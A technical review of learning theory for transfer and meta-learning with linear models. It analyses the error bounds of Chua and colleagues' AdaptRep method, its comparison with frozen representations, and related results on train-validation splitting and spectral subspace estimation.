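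The result changes when every task follows a linear model without noise. Both losses then have their minimum at the right vector, and the method without a split estimates it more accurately. If each task has as many examples as dimensions and both methods are tuned optimally, the squared errors without and with splitting are in the ratio 1.19 to 2. The best split in this setting reserves every example for validation, so it never adapts to a task. Bai and colleagues also found that not splitting worked better with neural networks on miniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs. With five classes and five labelled images of each, accuracy was 67.4 per cent without splitting and 63.6 per cent with it.

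In *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*, Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021) came to the opposite conclusion for representations. In their model the tasks share a k-dimensional subspace, but the learner may use up to d features. If each task's data is not split into training and validation parts, extra features always help to fit the label noise. A representation that keeps all d directions, and so contains no information about the subspace, can then come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss, and a new task needs on the order of d examples. With a split, fitting noise in the training part does not help to predict the validation part. As long as the noise is small but not zero, and the training part is large enough relative to k, the best representation has exactly k dimensions, so a new task needs only on the order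 of k examples.

In their simulation with d = 50, k = 5 and 15 examples of each new task, the test loss was 0.40 with splitting, 0.69 at best without it, and 0.38 with the true subspace. On Omniglot, a benchmark of handwritten characters, removing the split from iMAML reduced accuracy from 97.9 to 49.2 per cent with five classes and one example of each.

Saunshi and colleagues reconcile their results with those of Bai and colleagues by pointing out that Meta-MinibatchProx, the unsplit method in the earlier image experiments, has a penalty in its training objective, while their own unsplit version of iMAML had none. They also note that earlier theory without splitting relied on a penalty or a limit on the number of features.

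In the linear model, AdaptRep has both safeguards because B has only k columns and the penalties limit the changes Δ_t, so the failure that Saunshi and colleagues describe does not arise in the same form. But Bai and colleagues' theorem is weaker support than it might seem, because it covers noiseless tasks with a common coefficient vector, whereas Chua and colleagues' setting has label noise and a common subspace. If some tasks also lie outside the assumed radius, the argument about bias becomes a reason to split the data after all.

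### What source training takes for granted

Chua and colleagues analyse optimisation in the target phase but not in the source phase, where their theorem assumes an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that returns an exact minimiser of the source objective. This objective, like the frozen one, is not convex, and the doubled start does not help because the learner does not yet have B_0.

The proof uses this optimality assumption only to conclude that the solution's penalised loss is no higher than that of the true parameters. Any solution that meets this condition would do, including a local minimum. However, a learner cannot check the condition directly, because the true parameters are unknown.

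In their simulations, Chua and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that approximates second derivatives, and added a penalty to keep the sizes of B and the weights balanced. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan had shown that this penalty gives the frozen objective a favourable optimisation landscape, but Chua and colleagues cite no such result for AdaptRep. They ran each method from ten random starting points and reported the run that did best on the worst-case target task. A learner with only a few target examples could not choose a run this way, so the simulations are better evidence of how well good solutions perform than of how easily a learner can find one.

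The tuning also depends on quantities that a learner would not normally know. The formulas for λ and γ both contain the radius δ_0 and the noise level σ. But δ_0 cancels out of the combined strength √(λγ), so a learner that penalised the length of each residual directly would not need it for source training. The learner would still need δ_0 to set c_1 = δ_0 in the target phase, and the other settings of c_1 and c_2 depend on the target's true coefficients. Some later methods do not need the radius at all.

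Researchers have made some progress on whether practical algorithms reach good solutions. Zhou and colleagues proved that Meta-MinibatchProx, when run with stochastic gradient descent on a random batch of tasks at each step, converges to the best starting point if the losses are convex. For nonconvex losses, they proved only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor solution.

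Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022) obtained a stronger result for linear models in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*. They proved that MAML and ANIL, a variant that adapts only the final layer to each task, both recover the true representation, with an error that shrinks exponentially fast. This works because each task adapts its own final-layer weights, which lets diverse tasks improve the representation in all the directions that matter. The analysis assumes that a single representation fits every task exactly, so it does not establish that gradient methods can solve AdaptRep's source problem when the tasks share a representation only approximately.

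## How the error on a new task depends on the radius and the sample sizes

Assuming source training finds a minimiser of AdaptRep's objective, Chua and colleagues bound the error on the target for the linear model. Their bound has separate terms for the common representation, the weights and the deviations, and it grows quickly with the radius. In the running example, at δ_0 = 0.1, the guarantee for the least favourable target is barely better than the single-task rate.

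### The theorem

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- All tasks draw their inputs from one distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The whitened inputs are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The label noise is Gaussian with variance σ².
- Every task has the form θ_t = B w_t + δ_t, with δ_t no longer than about δ_0. The source weights have length of order 1 and are diverse.
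- Both n_S and n_T exceed d by a sufficiently large constant factor.

Write tr Σ for the sum of the input variances and ‖Σ‖ for the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Up to constants and logarithms, the average excess risk on the source tasks is then at most

r_S = σ²kd/(n_S T) + σδ_0 √(‖Σ‖ kd/(n_S T)) + σ²k/n_S + σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_S).

The target has three rates, for a learner that allows only for the target's own deviation, one that also corrects the errors in B_0, and one that ignores B_0:

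r_keep = σ²k/n_T + σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_T) + k r_S

r_fix = σ²k/n_T + σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_T) + R √(k r_S) σ √(tr Σ/n_T)

r_single = σ²d/n_T

The factor R is (‖w‖ + δ_0√κ)/√λ_min, where w is the target's weight vector, and λ_min and κ are the smallest eigenvalue and the condition number of Σ. With identity covariance and ‖w‖ = 1, R is 1 + δ_0. The theorem states that, with high probability, some setting of the tuning parameters achieves an excess risk on the order of the smallest of the three rates.

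The next table gives the meaning of each term and its value in the running example, with δ_0 = 0.1 and all constants set to 1.

| Term | What it pays for | Data that reduce it | Power of δ_0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ²kd/(n_S T) | Learning the kd entries of B | All source examples | 0 | 0.002 |
| σδ_0 √(‖Σ‖ kd/(n_S T)) | Separating B from the deviations | All source examples | 1 | 0.004 |
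| σ²k/n_S | Learning one source task's weights | That task's examples | 0 | 0.001 |
| σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_S) | Learning one source task's deviation | That task's examples | 1 | 0.032 |
| σ²k/n_T | Learning the target's weights | Target examples | 0 | 0.005 |
| σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_T) | Learning the target's deviation | Target examples | 1 | 0.071 |
| k r_S | Leaving the errors in B_0 | Source examples | up to 1 | 0.391 |
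| R √(k r_S) σ √(tr Σ/n_T) | Correcting the errors in B_0 | Source and target examples | about ½ | 0.486 |
| σ²d/n_T | Learning all d coefficients afresh | Target examples | 0 | 0.5 |

The four source terms add up to r_S = 0.039, most of which comes from learning each source task's deviation. The target rates are r_keep = 0.47, r_fix = 0.56 and r_single = 0.5.

The main text of the preprint by Chua and colleagues gives a much smaller r_fix, which would be about 0.10 here. The derivation in its appendix supports the larger value, and the published theorem has the same form as the appendix result.

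### How much noise a deviation can absorb

The terms with tr Σ come from a short calculation. Suppose a learner knows B w and only has to estimate the deviation, from n examples with inputs X and label noise z. If its estimate is off by a vector β, half the average squared training error changes by

½ βᵀ(XᵀX/n)β − vᵀβ, where v = Xᵀz/n.

The first part is the true increase in loss from using a wrong β. The second part is an apparent reduction in loss, which arises because β happens to fit the noise. The learner can therefore select a wrong β only if vᵀβ is large enough to outweigh the true increase, so the largest possible value of vᵀβ limits the error.

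For given inputs, v has mean zero and an average squared length of σ² tr(XᵀX/n)/n, which is about σ² tr Σ/n. Among all β of length at most δ_0, the product vᵀβ is largest when β points along v, and it then equals δ_0 times the length of v, or about

σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n).

The true and estimated deviations may each have length δ_0, so β can be twice as long, but this changes only the constant. In the running example, v has length 0.71 for the target data and the product is 0.071. If the length of β were not limited, β would be close to v when XᵀX/n is close to the identity, and the squared error would be σ²d/n_T = 0.5, the single-task rate.

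This bound is useful mainly because it depends on the inputs' total variance rather than their number. Suppose ten of the 1,000 coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01, so tr Σ is about 20. The target's deviation then contributes 0.010 to the bound instead of 0.071, and r_keep falls from 0.47 to 0.13. The single-task rate remains 0.5, because least squares has to estimate every coefficient however little its input varies.

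With identity covariance, the bound's 0.071 term for learning a deviation of length 0.1 cannot be tight. A learner that knew the central subspace and ignored the deviation would add only 0.01 to its error.

### From the source tasks to the target

The proof of the source bound starts from the fact that the minimiser's penalised loss is no higher than that of the true parameters. Expanding the squares shows that the average squared error of the source predictions is at most a multiple of the inner product between those errors and the label noise, plus the penalties at the true parameters. The proof then limits how closely the errors can align with the noise.

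The coefficient error in each task is the sum of two differences. The first is between B w_t and its estimate, each of which lies in a k-dimensional subspace. The second is between two short deviations, for which the calculation in the previous subsection gives σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_S).

The subspace differences for all T tasks lie in one space of at most 2k dimensions. If that space were fixed in advance, each task's noise would have a squared length of about 2kσ² within it. But the learner uses the labels to choose B_0, so the space may fit the noise. The proof therefore covers the set of possible spaces with a fine grid and bounds the noise at every grid point simultaneously. The logarithm of the number of grid points is kd up to a logarithmic factor, so the total squared length of the noise across tasks is about σ²(kT + kd). Dividing by n_S T gives the two terms without δ_0.

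The remaining term arises because a subspace difference and a deviation can partly cancel. The subspace part of the error can then exceed the total error by up to about δ_0 √‖Σ‖, and it can fit correspondingly more noise.

Chua and colleagues make the two penalties together strong enough that a longer deviation always increases the penalty by more than it can reduce the training loss by fitting noise.

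The next step is to convert source error into an error in the subspace. Let P be the projection onto the directions that B_0 misses, and take Σ to be the identity. A source task with weights w_t loses ‖P B w_t‖² if it uses B_0 without adapting it. The average of this loss over the source tasks is at least

(σ_k(W)²/T) ‖P B‖_F²,

and diversity makes σ_k(W)²/T at least of order 1/k. An average source loss of r_S therefore allows ‖P B‖_F² to be as large as about k r_S. For example, suppose B_0 misses one of ten features and the source tasks use all ten equally. On average only a tenth of a source task's squared weight is on the missing feature, whereas a target may depend on it entirely.

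As under exact sharing, the factor k disappears when the target task's weights favour no direction, so k r_S becomes r_S. Chua and colleagues give the bound in this form in the summary at the start of their paper. In the running example, this lowers r_keep from 0.47 to 0.115.

On the target task, refitting k weights adds σ²k/n_T to the error, and learning a deviation adds σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_T). The sum of these two terms and the error that remains in B_0 is r_keep. To obtain r_fix, the learner enlarges the ball so that it also contains the correction to B_0. That correction has length about R √(k r_S), and the calculation for a ball gives the error from learning it.

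### A gap in the transfer step

AdaptRep adapts B_0 to each source task, so the source error can be small even when B_0 is wrong. The conversion from source error to subspace error does not account for this. According to the preprint's proof, the source error still bounds ‖P B‖_F², but a small example contradicts that claim.

Let d = 2, k = 1 and B = (1, 0), and suppose every source task has the coefficient vector (1, 0.1), which is within 0.1 of B. With unlimited data, AdaptRep learns the direction (1, 0.1) and fits every source task exactly with no deviations, even though the sine of the angle between this direction and B is about 0.1. A target at (1, −0.1) is also within 0.1 of B, but it is 0.2 away from the learned direction.

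With several features, the effect can accumulate. For example, suppose there are ten features e1 to e10 and one extra direction f, and each source task has the coefficient vector e_i + 0.1 f for one of the ten features. AdaptRep then learns the subspace spanned by these ten vectors. A target that weights the ten features equally and has no deviation lies at a squared distance of 0.09 from that subspace. For a target with random weights, the average squared distance is 0.009.

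The rates therefore need an allowance of up to order kδ_0² for the least favourable target, or δ_0² for an average one, before further adaptation. In the running example, this is enough to cancel the narrow advantage of 0.47 over 0.5 for the least favourable target, but it hardly affects the comparison for an average target, where r_keep is 0.115. The figures below follow the theorem as stated and omit the allowance.

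### When each rate is the smallest

The formulas support only part of Chua and colleagues' account of the three rates, which they describe as suited to increasing amounts of target data. In their account, a learner with very little target data should leave the errors in B_0 alone, one with more can correct them, and one with plenty can ignore B_0.

Leaving the errors alone costs k r_S. For identity covariance and weights of length 1, correcting them costs at least

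√(k r_S × σ²d/n_T),

which is the geometric mean of k r_S and the single-task rate. A geometric mean lies between the two numbers. If k r_S is below the single-task rate, leaving the errors alone is cheaper than correcting them. If k r_S is above it, learning the target from scratch is cheaper. Up to constants, r_fix is therefore never the smallest. The same holds for any other covariance, because tr Σ is at least d times the smallest eigenvalue, which appears in R.

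Tian and colleagues restate the guarantee as the smaller of two rates, which are equivalent to r_keep and r_single. r_keep is the smaller mainly when the errors in the learned representation satisfy k r_S < σ²d/n_T and the radius satisfies δ_0 < σ√(d/n_T), for identity covariance. In the running example, k r_S is 0.39 against a limit of 0.5, and δ_0 is 0.1 against a limit of 0.71. Although the radius is well within its limit, it also makes the source tasks harder to learn from, and the factor k magnifies the resulting error.

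### The radius at which the advantage ends

With the sample sizes of the running example, r_keep is a linear function of the radius:

r_keep = 0.035 + 4.32 δ_0.

For a fixed target, the bound is 0.035 when the radius δ_0 is 0, the same as under exact sharing. It rises to 0.078 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.25 at 0.05, and reaches the single-task rate of 0.5 at about 0.11. For an average target, the bound is 0.008 + 1.07 δ_0, which stays below the single-task rate until δ_0 is about 0.46. With unlimited data for each source task, r_S vanishes, and the radius at which the bound reaches the single-task rate rises to 0.70 for both kinds of target.

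The next table changes one sample size at a time and keeps δ_0 at 0.1.

| Setting | r_S | r_keep, least favourable target | r_keep, average target | r_fix | r_single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.039 | 0.467 | 0.115 | 0.562 | 0.5 |
| T = 50 | 0.067 | 0.743 | 0.142 | 0.711 | 0.5 |
| T = 5,000 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.110 | 0.531 | 0.5 |
| T unlimited | 0.033 | 0.402 | 0.108 | 0.520 | 0.5 |
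| n_S = 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.342 | 0.5 |
| n_S unlimited | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.5 |
| n_T = 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.479 | 0.127 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| n_T = 4,000 | 0.039 | 0.443 | 0.092 | 0.396 | 0.25 |
| n_T = 20,000 | 0.039 | 0.414 | 0.062 | 0.177 | 0.05 |

Using ten times as many source tasks lowers r_keep for the least favourable target from 0.467 to 0.418, while using ten times as many examples per task lowers it to 0.193, although both changes add the same number of examples. More examples per task help more because each source task has its own weights and its own deviation, and other tasks' examples provide no information about either. The terms σ²k/n_S and σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_S) account for the error in estimating the weights and deviations, so they don't depend on the number of tasks.

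This error is unavoidable in some form for the source tasks' own predictions. It is less clear that the target task must incur it too, since the target needs only B_0. Errors in separate tasks' weights and deviations could partly cancel when the learner combines the tasks to find a subspace. The proof cannot account for this cancellation because its only measure of B_0's quality is the average error of the source predictions.

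According to this bound, a learner with a fixed total number of source examples should use fewer source tasks with more examples each, provided the tasks remain diverse. If the 5,000,000 source examples came from 50 tasks with 100,000 examples each, r_keep would be 0.24 instead of 0.47.

With enough target data, the source tasks become unnecessary. The single-task rate falls below r_keep at about 2,160 target examples for the least favourable target and about 15,300 for an average target.

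### Whether this is few-shot learning

The theorem requires n_T to exceed d by a constant factor, so the target task in the running example needs more than 1,000 examples, which is a lot for a few-shot method. If the tasks shared a representation exactly, n_T would only have to exceed k = 10 by a constant factor.

The proof needs the larger sample to convert the error on the target's training inputs into the error on new inputs. It requires the sample covariance XᵀX/n_T to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 times Σ in every direction. This is impossible if n_T is smaller than d, because the training inputs do not vary in some directions. A deviation in such a direction does not affect the training labels, so it cannot be detected from the target data.

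Even 2,000 examples do not meet the proof's condition, which requires the sample variance in every direction to be between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true variance. For Gaussian inputs with n_T = 2d, this ratio ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9, depending on the direction. Meeting the condition takes about 420 examples per dimension, or 420,000 here. The limits 0.9 and 1.1 are chosen for convenience, and wider ones would give a similar theorem with worse constants, but this is another reason to treat the numerical values as rough.

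The theorem thus describes a saving in examples among learners that could already fit the target alone. With unlimited data for each source task, the target rate at 2,000 examples is 0.076, and learning alone would take about 13,200 examples to match it. When k/n_T is negligible and the covariance is the identity, the single-task rate exceeds the target rate by a factor of

(σ/δ_0) √(d/n_T).

With δ_0 = 0.1, this factor is 10 at n_T = 1,000 and falls to 1 at n_T = 100,000. A smaller radius therefore increases the saving and extends the range of sample sizes over which it occurs.

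Transfer can still help when n_T is much smaller than d, if the learner does not estimate the deviation. Suppose it is given the central subspace and fits only ten weights to 100 target examples. At the nominal rate, estimating the weights adds 0.10 to the excess risk and ignoring the deviation adds at most 0.01, for a total of about 0.11. This is few-shot learning in the usual sense, but it relies on source training to find a good central subspace, which adaptation on the target does not improve.

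Later work on linear models has mostly kept the requirement. Tian and colleagues assume that every task in their multi-task problem has at least a constant times d + log T examples, and call this a standard condition. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies a target task learned jointly with auxiliary tasks on the same inputs. It derives exact expected errors for ordinary regression, where all the tasks share one coefficient vector, and bounds for two-layer linear networks, where the tasks share a layer of features. The regression results need more than d + 1 examples, and the network results need more than d + 3.

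Liu and colleagues' network bound includes a term for how far the tasks are from fitting a shared layer of the chosen width. More examples do not reduce this term, because only the output weights can be adapted to each task.

Chua and colleagues' theorem for two-layer neural networks sets no lower limit on n_T that depends on d. It allows a smaller target sample because it covers a much narrower set of deviations. Each task's change to the representation must be a combination of k fixed matrices, so k numbers describe it. Their logistic regression theorem, which lets the source tasks' deviations point in any direction, again requires n_T to be at least of order d.

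## When a single frozen representation fails

Because a learner can adapt any representation to the target, it could avoid AdaptRep's harder source problem by training one frozen representation on the source tasks and adapting it only at the end. Chua and colleagues constructed a family of linear tasks in which this shortcut fails. Even with unlimited source data, frozen training finds the wrong subspace, and the target data cannot make up for it. However, the failure depends on limiting the frozen representation to k features, so the example does not show that a frozen representation with more features would fail.

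### The construction

The inputs are Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates. Of the d coordinates, k have variance 1 and the other d − k have a small variance ε. Let E be the k-dimensional space of high-variance directions. The coefficient vector of task t is

θ_t = B w_t/√(2ε) + δ_t.

All tasks share B, which the learner does not know. Its columns are orthonormal and lie among the low-variance directions, while the deviation δ_t lies in E. For each task, w_t and δ_t are drawn independently as unit vectors with no preferred direction.

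A coefficient vector θ gives predictions with mean square θ^T Σ θ. This is ε × 1/(2ε) = 1/2 for the shared part, B w_t/√(2ε), and 1 × 1 = 1 for the deviation, so the deviation contributes twice as much to the mean square of the predictions.

The order is reversed when the two parts are measured by length. Chua and colleagues set ε = k/d, which is 0.01 in the running example, where d = 1,000 and k = 10. The shared part then has length √50, or about 7.07, and the deviation has length 1.

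| | Shared part | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Where it lies | 10 unknown directions among the 990 with variance 0.01 | The 10 directions with variance 1 |
| Length | 7.07 | 1 |
| Mean squared prediction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bound on the error from learning it on the target | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The last row applies the earlier formula for learning a vector of limited length, σ × length × √(tr Σ/n_T), with tr Σ = 19.9 and n_T = 2,000. The single-task rate is 0.5. A good starting representation should therefore contain the shared part, which takes many target samples to learn, and leave the deviation, which takes few, to the target phase. In the published version of their paper, Chua and colleagues explain the example in these terms. Frozen training looks for the subspace that captures most of the predictions, but a small prediction error does not imply a small error in the coefficients.

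The example satisfies the assumptions of their theorem once B absorbs the factor 1/√(2ε), so that the weights have length 1 and the radius δ_0 is 1. This is a modest deviation in parameters, since a task's subspace has to tilt only about 8 degrees from the central one to include θ_t.

### The subspace that each method learns

With unlimited data, the loss of a frozen representation is the mean square of the predictions it cannot reproduce, averaged over tasks. The average mean squared prediction is 1/(2k) along each column of B for the shared part and 1/k along each axis of E for the deviation. The two parts are independent and average to zero, so there are no cross terms. Frozen training is therefore equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions with the largest values. In the running example, these values are 0.05 for each shared direction and 0.1 for each direction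 in E, so frozen training keeps E and discards all of B.

The average excess risk on the source tasks is then 0.5. Keeping B would give 1, so the learned representation is better by the criterion used in frozen training. But every direction in E is perpendicular to every column of B, so all k principal angles between the learned subspace and the intended one are 90 degrees.

AdaptRep finds B. Chua and colleagues infer this from their general theorem, which relies on the flawed step from source error to subspace error. For this family, a direct argument avoids that step, at least with unlimited data and a hard limit of 1 on the length of each task's residual. Take any k-dimensional subspace V. Let x be the total squared length of the parts of B's columns that lie outside V, and let y be the same quantity for the k axes of E. The squared distance from θ_t to V, averaged over tasks, is

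(x/(2ε) + y)/k.

V has only k dimensions, so it cannot cover all 2k directions, and x + y is at least k. If V is the span of B, then x = 0 and y = k, and the average is 1. For any other V, the average in the running example is at least 1 + 49x/k, which exceeds 1, so some task lies further than 1 from V and AdaptRep cannot fit it within the limit. The span of B is therefore the only subspace that allows a perfect fit to every task.

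In the earlier counterexample, all the source tasks deviated in the same direction, and AdaptRep could absorb that direction into the centre. Here the deviations point in opposite directions equally often, so tilting V towards one task's deviation moves it away from another's.

### What remains possible on the target

Suppose the learner now receives the frozen subspace and n_T target examples. Chua and colleagues proved that, when n_T exceeds d by a large enough constant factor, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

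σ²d/n_T.

This is the single-task rate. The bound covers every estimator of the form B̂w + δ, where B̂ spans the frozen subspace. Since δ can be any d-dimensional vector, this form excludes no estimator. The bound therefore covers the target steps of iMAML, of MetaOptNet, which fits the final predictor by convex optimisation, and of R2D2, which fits it by a closed formula.

The proof uses the fact that frozen training returns E whatever B is. A learner could identify E from the input variances without any labels, so the frozen subspace gives it no information about B. The worst case ranges over all possible B, so the low-variance part of the target can point in any of d − k directions. The possible targets include every coefficient vector whose mean squared prediction is at most 1/2.

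Chua and colleagues then choose 2^d candidates from this set that are far enough apart that confusing them causes a large error, but too close together for a learner to identify the right one reliably from n_T noisy labels. The distance at which this is possible grows with the noise and the dimension and shrinks with the sample size, which gives a squared error of order σ²d/n_T. The argument also needs n_T to be at least about 0.35σ²d. Ignoring the low-variance coordinates adds at most 1/2 to the error, and with less data the rate would exceed that bound.

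The constant in the proof is about 0.0027, so the proven lower bound in the running example is only 0.0014. The classical formula for estimating a vector of limited length in many dimensions gives a sharper figure. If the mean squared prediction is at most r² and the single-task rate is ρ, the smallest worst-case error is about r²ρ/(r² + ρ). With r² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.25. Shrinking the regression estimate towards zero halves the nominal error, but no method given only E can do much better.

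The theorem limits a learner that keeps only k directions from the source phase. The source data are enough to recover B, because its columns are the next k principal directions after those of E.

### The size of the gap

For AdaptRep, Chua and colleagues derive an excess risk of at most the order of

min(σ/√n_T, σ²d/n_T),

with k constant and ε = k/d. They assume that n_T is of order d, that n_S is at least n_T, and that the source tasks together have at least on the order of d² examples. The first rate comes from the target term σδ_0 √(tr Σ/n_T). The radius is 1, and tr Σ is less than 2k because the d − k small variances add up to less than k. This total does not grow with d, so neither does the cost of learning a deviation.

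When n_T is proportional to d, the error after frozen training stays above a positive constant however large n_T and d become, while the bound for AdaptRep falls as 1/√n_T. The next table uses k = 2, σ = 1, n_T = 2d and unlimited source data. The third column uses the sharper formula for the frozen case, and the fourth is AdaptRep's bound with its constants set to 1.

| d | n_T | Least possible error after frozen training | AdaptRep bound |
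|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Chua and colleagues say the separation widens as n_T grows, but this is true only if d grows too. For a fixed d, the single-task rate falls as 1/n_T and eventually drops below the 1/√n_T rate, which falls more slowly. With d = 1,000 and k = 2, this happens at about 250,000 target examples.

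Treating k as constant also hides how much it can weaken the guarantee. The running example has more than d² source examples in total, but k = 10. The average source bound r_S is 0.092, so the allowance k r_S for the least favourable target is 0.92. This exceeds 0.5, the largest loss that any error in the shared part could cause, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement for such a target. The bound for an average target is 0.20. With unlimited source data, the bound is 0.105 for both kinds of target.

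AdaptRep's advantage also depends on the inputs' units. If a learner first whitens the inputs, so that every coordinate has variance 1, the shared part has length 0.71 and the deviation still has length 1. With a total variance of 1,000, the bound on learning the deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.71, above the single-task rate. The radius no longer identifies B either, because every task now lies within 0.71 of E. Whitening does not change what frozen training learns, since its objective depends only on predictions. AdaptRep therefore does better in this example because a limit on coefficient length, in the original units, happens to describe the deviations well. Using that limit may be reasonable if the learner knows that the units carry information.

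### The simulation

Chua and colleagues tested the linear example with k = 2 and label noise of standard deviation 2. They varied the number of target examples from 4 to 100 and scaled d in proportion. Both methods received 1,000 source tasks with 10d examples each, far more than the total of d² examples that the theory requires at these sizes. They ran each method ten times and, for the best run, averaged the excess risk on the worst-case target over 1,000 fresh draws of the target data.

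They measured the sine of the largest principal angle between each learned subspace and B. The theory predicts 1 for frozen training and 0 for AdaptRep when source data are unlimited. In the simulation, frozen training failed to learn B and AdaptRep succeeded. AdaptRep also had a much lower excess risk on the worst-case target, and the gap grew with n_T. The comparison included ordinary regression on the target data and a learner given the true B.

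These results support the account of which subspace each method learns, even when source data is finite. They do not show how often real tasks have this structure, because the simulation draws its tasks from the family built to make frozen training fail. Both methods also used two features throughout.

### The same example with ReLU units

Chua and colleagues extend the example to a two-layer network whose hidden units compute max(0, z), known as ReLU units. The network has 2k of them in pairs with opposite input weights, a and −a. The difference between the two outputs of a pair is

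max(0, a^T x) − max(0, −a^T x) = a^T x,

so k pairs can reproduce any linear function of k features.

The input weights can also change slightly during adaptation, using the linear approximation that holds when the network stays close to its starting point. For almost every input, exactly one unit of each pair is active. In this approximation, if adaptation adds δ/k to the input weights of every unit, the k active units together add δ^T x to the prediction. The network can therefore represent every task of the linear example exactly.

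The results also carry over. With unlimited source data, frozen training again leaves a worst-case target error of order σ²d/n_T. AdaptRep achieves σ²/n_T + σ/√n_T, up to logarithmic factors, when k is constant and ε = k/d. This bound covers error on the target's training inputs, not on new ones. The extension shows that frozen training can fail in a network with nonlinear units, but the tasks are still linear functions of the input.

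### A frozen representation with 2k features

Chua and colleagues hold the width of the frozen representation at k and do not consider a wider one. Doubling the width removes the failure. Every θ_t is the sum of a vector in the span of B and a vector in E, so all the coefficient vectors lie in one 2k-dimensional space. A frozen representation with 2k features can contain that space and fit every source task exactly. With unlimited data, frozen training will find this representation, because any other would leave some error on the source tasks.

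The target then needs only 2k weights, and its excess risk is about

2kσ²/n_T.

In the running example this is 0.01, compared with AdaptRep's 0.105 under unlimited source data. With k = 2, d = 10,000 and n_T = 20,000, it is 0.0002, compared with 0.014. The wide frozen representation also needs somewhat more than 2k target examples, while AdaptRep's theorem requires more than d.

Finite source data do not reverse the result. The source tasks use all 2k directions fairly evenly, since the weakest has two-thirds of the average predictive value, so the bound of Du and colleagues for exact sharing applies with 2k in place of k. In the running example it gives

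2kd/(n_S T) + 2k/n_T = 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014

for an average target, against 0.20 for AdaptRep. For the least favourable target it gives 0.13, where AdaptRep's theorem guarantees no improvement. In the simulation, a frozen representation of width four would have had a nominal excess risk of 0.16 at 100 target examples. The corresponding bound for AdaptRep is about 0.48, even if source training recovers B exactly. For the ReLU network, the same remedy takes 4k units instead of 2k.

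A learner would not need to know in advance that the right width is 2k, because held-out source data would clearly show where the improvement ends. In the running example, each feature beyond the tenth lowers the average source loss by 0.05 until there are twenty, and further features bring no improvement. Stopping between ten and twenty is risky, however, because a representation with fifteen features contains E and only five of the ten shared directions. A target that depends on the other five is no better off than with ten features.

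### Deviations in many directions

The running example concentrates its deviations in k directions for simplicity. If they were spread over many directions, a moderate increase in width could not capture them. Suppose the inputs all have variance 1, the shared part has length 1, and the deviations have length 0.1 and are spread evenly over the other 990 directions. An extra feature then reduces the average squared error by about 0.01/990, or 0.00001, but fitting its weight on the target adds σ²/n_T = 0.0005, about fifty times as much. Capturing all the deviations would take 1,000 features, which gives the single-task rate of 0.5.

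But spreading out the deviations also removes the original problem. Each shared direction now accounts for 0.1 of the average squared prediction, 10,000 times as much as any direction of the deviations. With enough source data, frozen training at width ten learns B correctly. Freezing B on the target too leaves an error of 0.01 from the deviation. The learner must adapt to the target to reduce that error, but it does not need a starting point trained by AdaptRep.

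Frozen training ranks directions by their average squared prediction, so a deviation direction can displace a shared one only if it ranks higher. Suppose source data are unlimited and the target comes from the same distribution as the source tasks. Including a direction then reduces target error on average if its average squared prediction exceeds σ²/n_T, the error added by estimating its weight. If the shared direction meets this condition, so does the deviation direction that displaced it, and the learner should widen the representation to hold both.

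This argument does not cover a target chosen adversarially, which may depend heavily on a direction that the source tasks rarely use. It also does not help when something else fixes the width, such as the network architecture or a shortage of source data, since each extra feature adds d parameters to learn. In those cases the hard example still applies. Frozen training can use its k features for differences between tasks that the target could have learned easily, and discard what the tasks have in common.

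In their preprint, Chua and colleagues conclude from the example that including fine-tuning in source training is "provably necessary" for success in this setting. In the published version, they call it "provably sufficient" for handling tasks that do not share a representation exactly. The second wording is more accurate, because a frozen representation with twice as many features also succeeds in the same setting.

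## The best achievable error and how close the methods come

Chua and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on AdaptRep's error, but it does not show whether that error is inherent in the problem or comes from the method or its proof. For linear regression, Tian and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every method, and nearly matched it with an estimate that needs only ordinary regressions and one matrix decomposition. In the running example with deviations of length 0.1, their bound on the target's excess risk can be as low as 0.018, while AdaptRep's bound is 0.115 even for an average target.

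### The spectral estimate

The method first runs a separate least-squares regression on each source task. It places the T estimated coefficient vectors side by side in a d × T matrix and computes the singular value decomposition. The k leading left singular vectors span the estimated central subspace, which is the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most of the columns' total squared length. The method then refits each task's k weights within that subspace, and a final correction step protects tasks that do not fit it. Each step has an efficient algorithm, so the guarantee holds without the oracle that AdaptRep's source phase assumes.

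If the tasks shared a representation exactly and the regressions had no error, the matrix would be BW and its singular vectors would span the shared subspace. In practice the matrix is

BW + D + N,

where the columns of D are the deviations δ_t and the columns of N are the regression errors. Wedin's theorem, a standard result on perturbed matrices, limits how far D and N can turn the leading singular vectors. If B has orthonormal columns and the perturbation is not too large, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and central subspaces is at most a constant times

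(‖D‖_2 + ‖N‖_2)/σ_k(W).

An outside direction can displace one of the k signal directions only if the perturbation is about as strong as the weakest of them. For example, suppose d = 2, k = 1 and two tasks have coefficient vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Measured from the first axis, D has norm 0.1 and the signal has singular value √2, so their ratio is 0.071. The leading singular vector turns by only 0.050 radians, to the average of the two tasks. If the vectors are instead (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), it does not turn.

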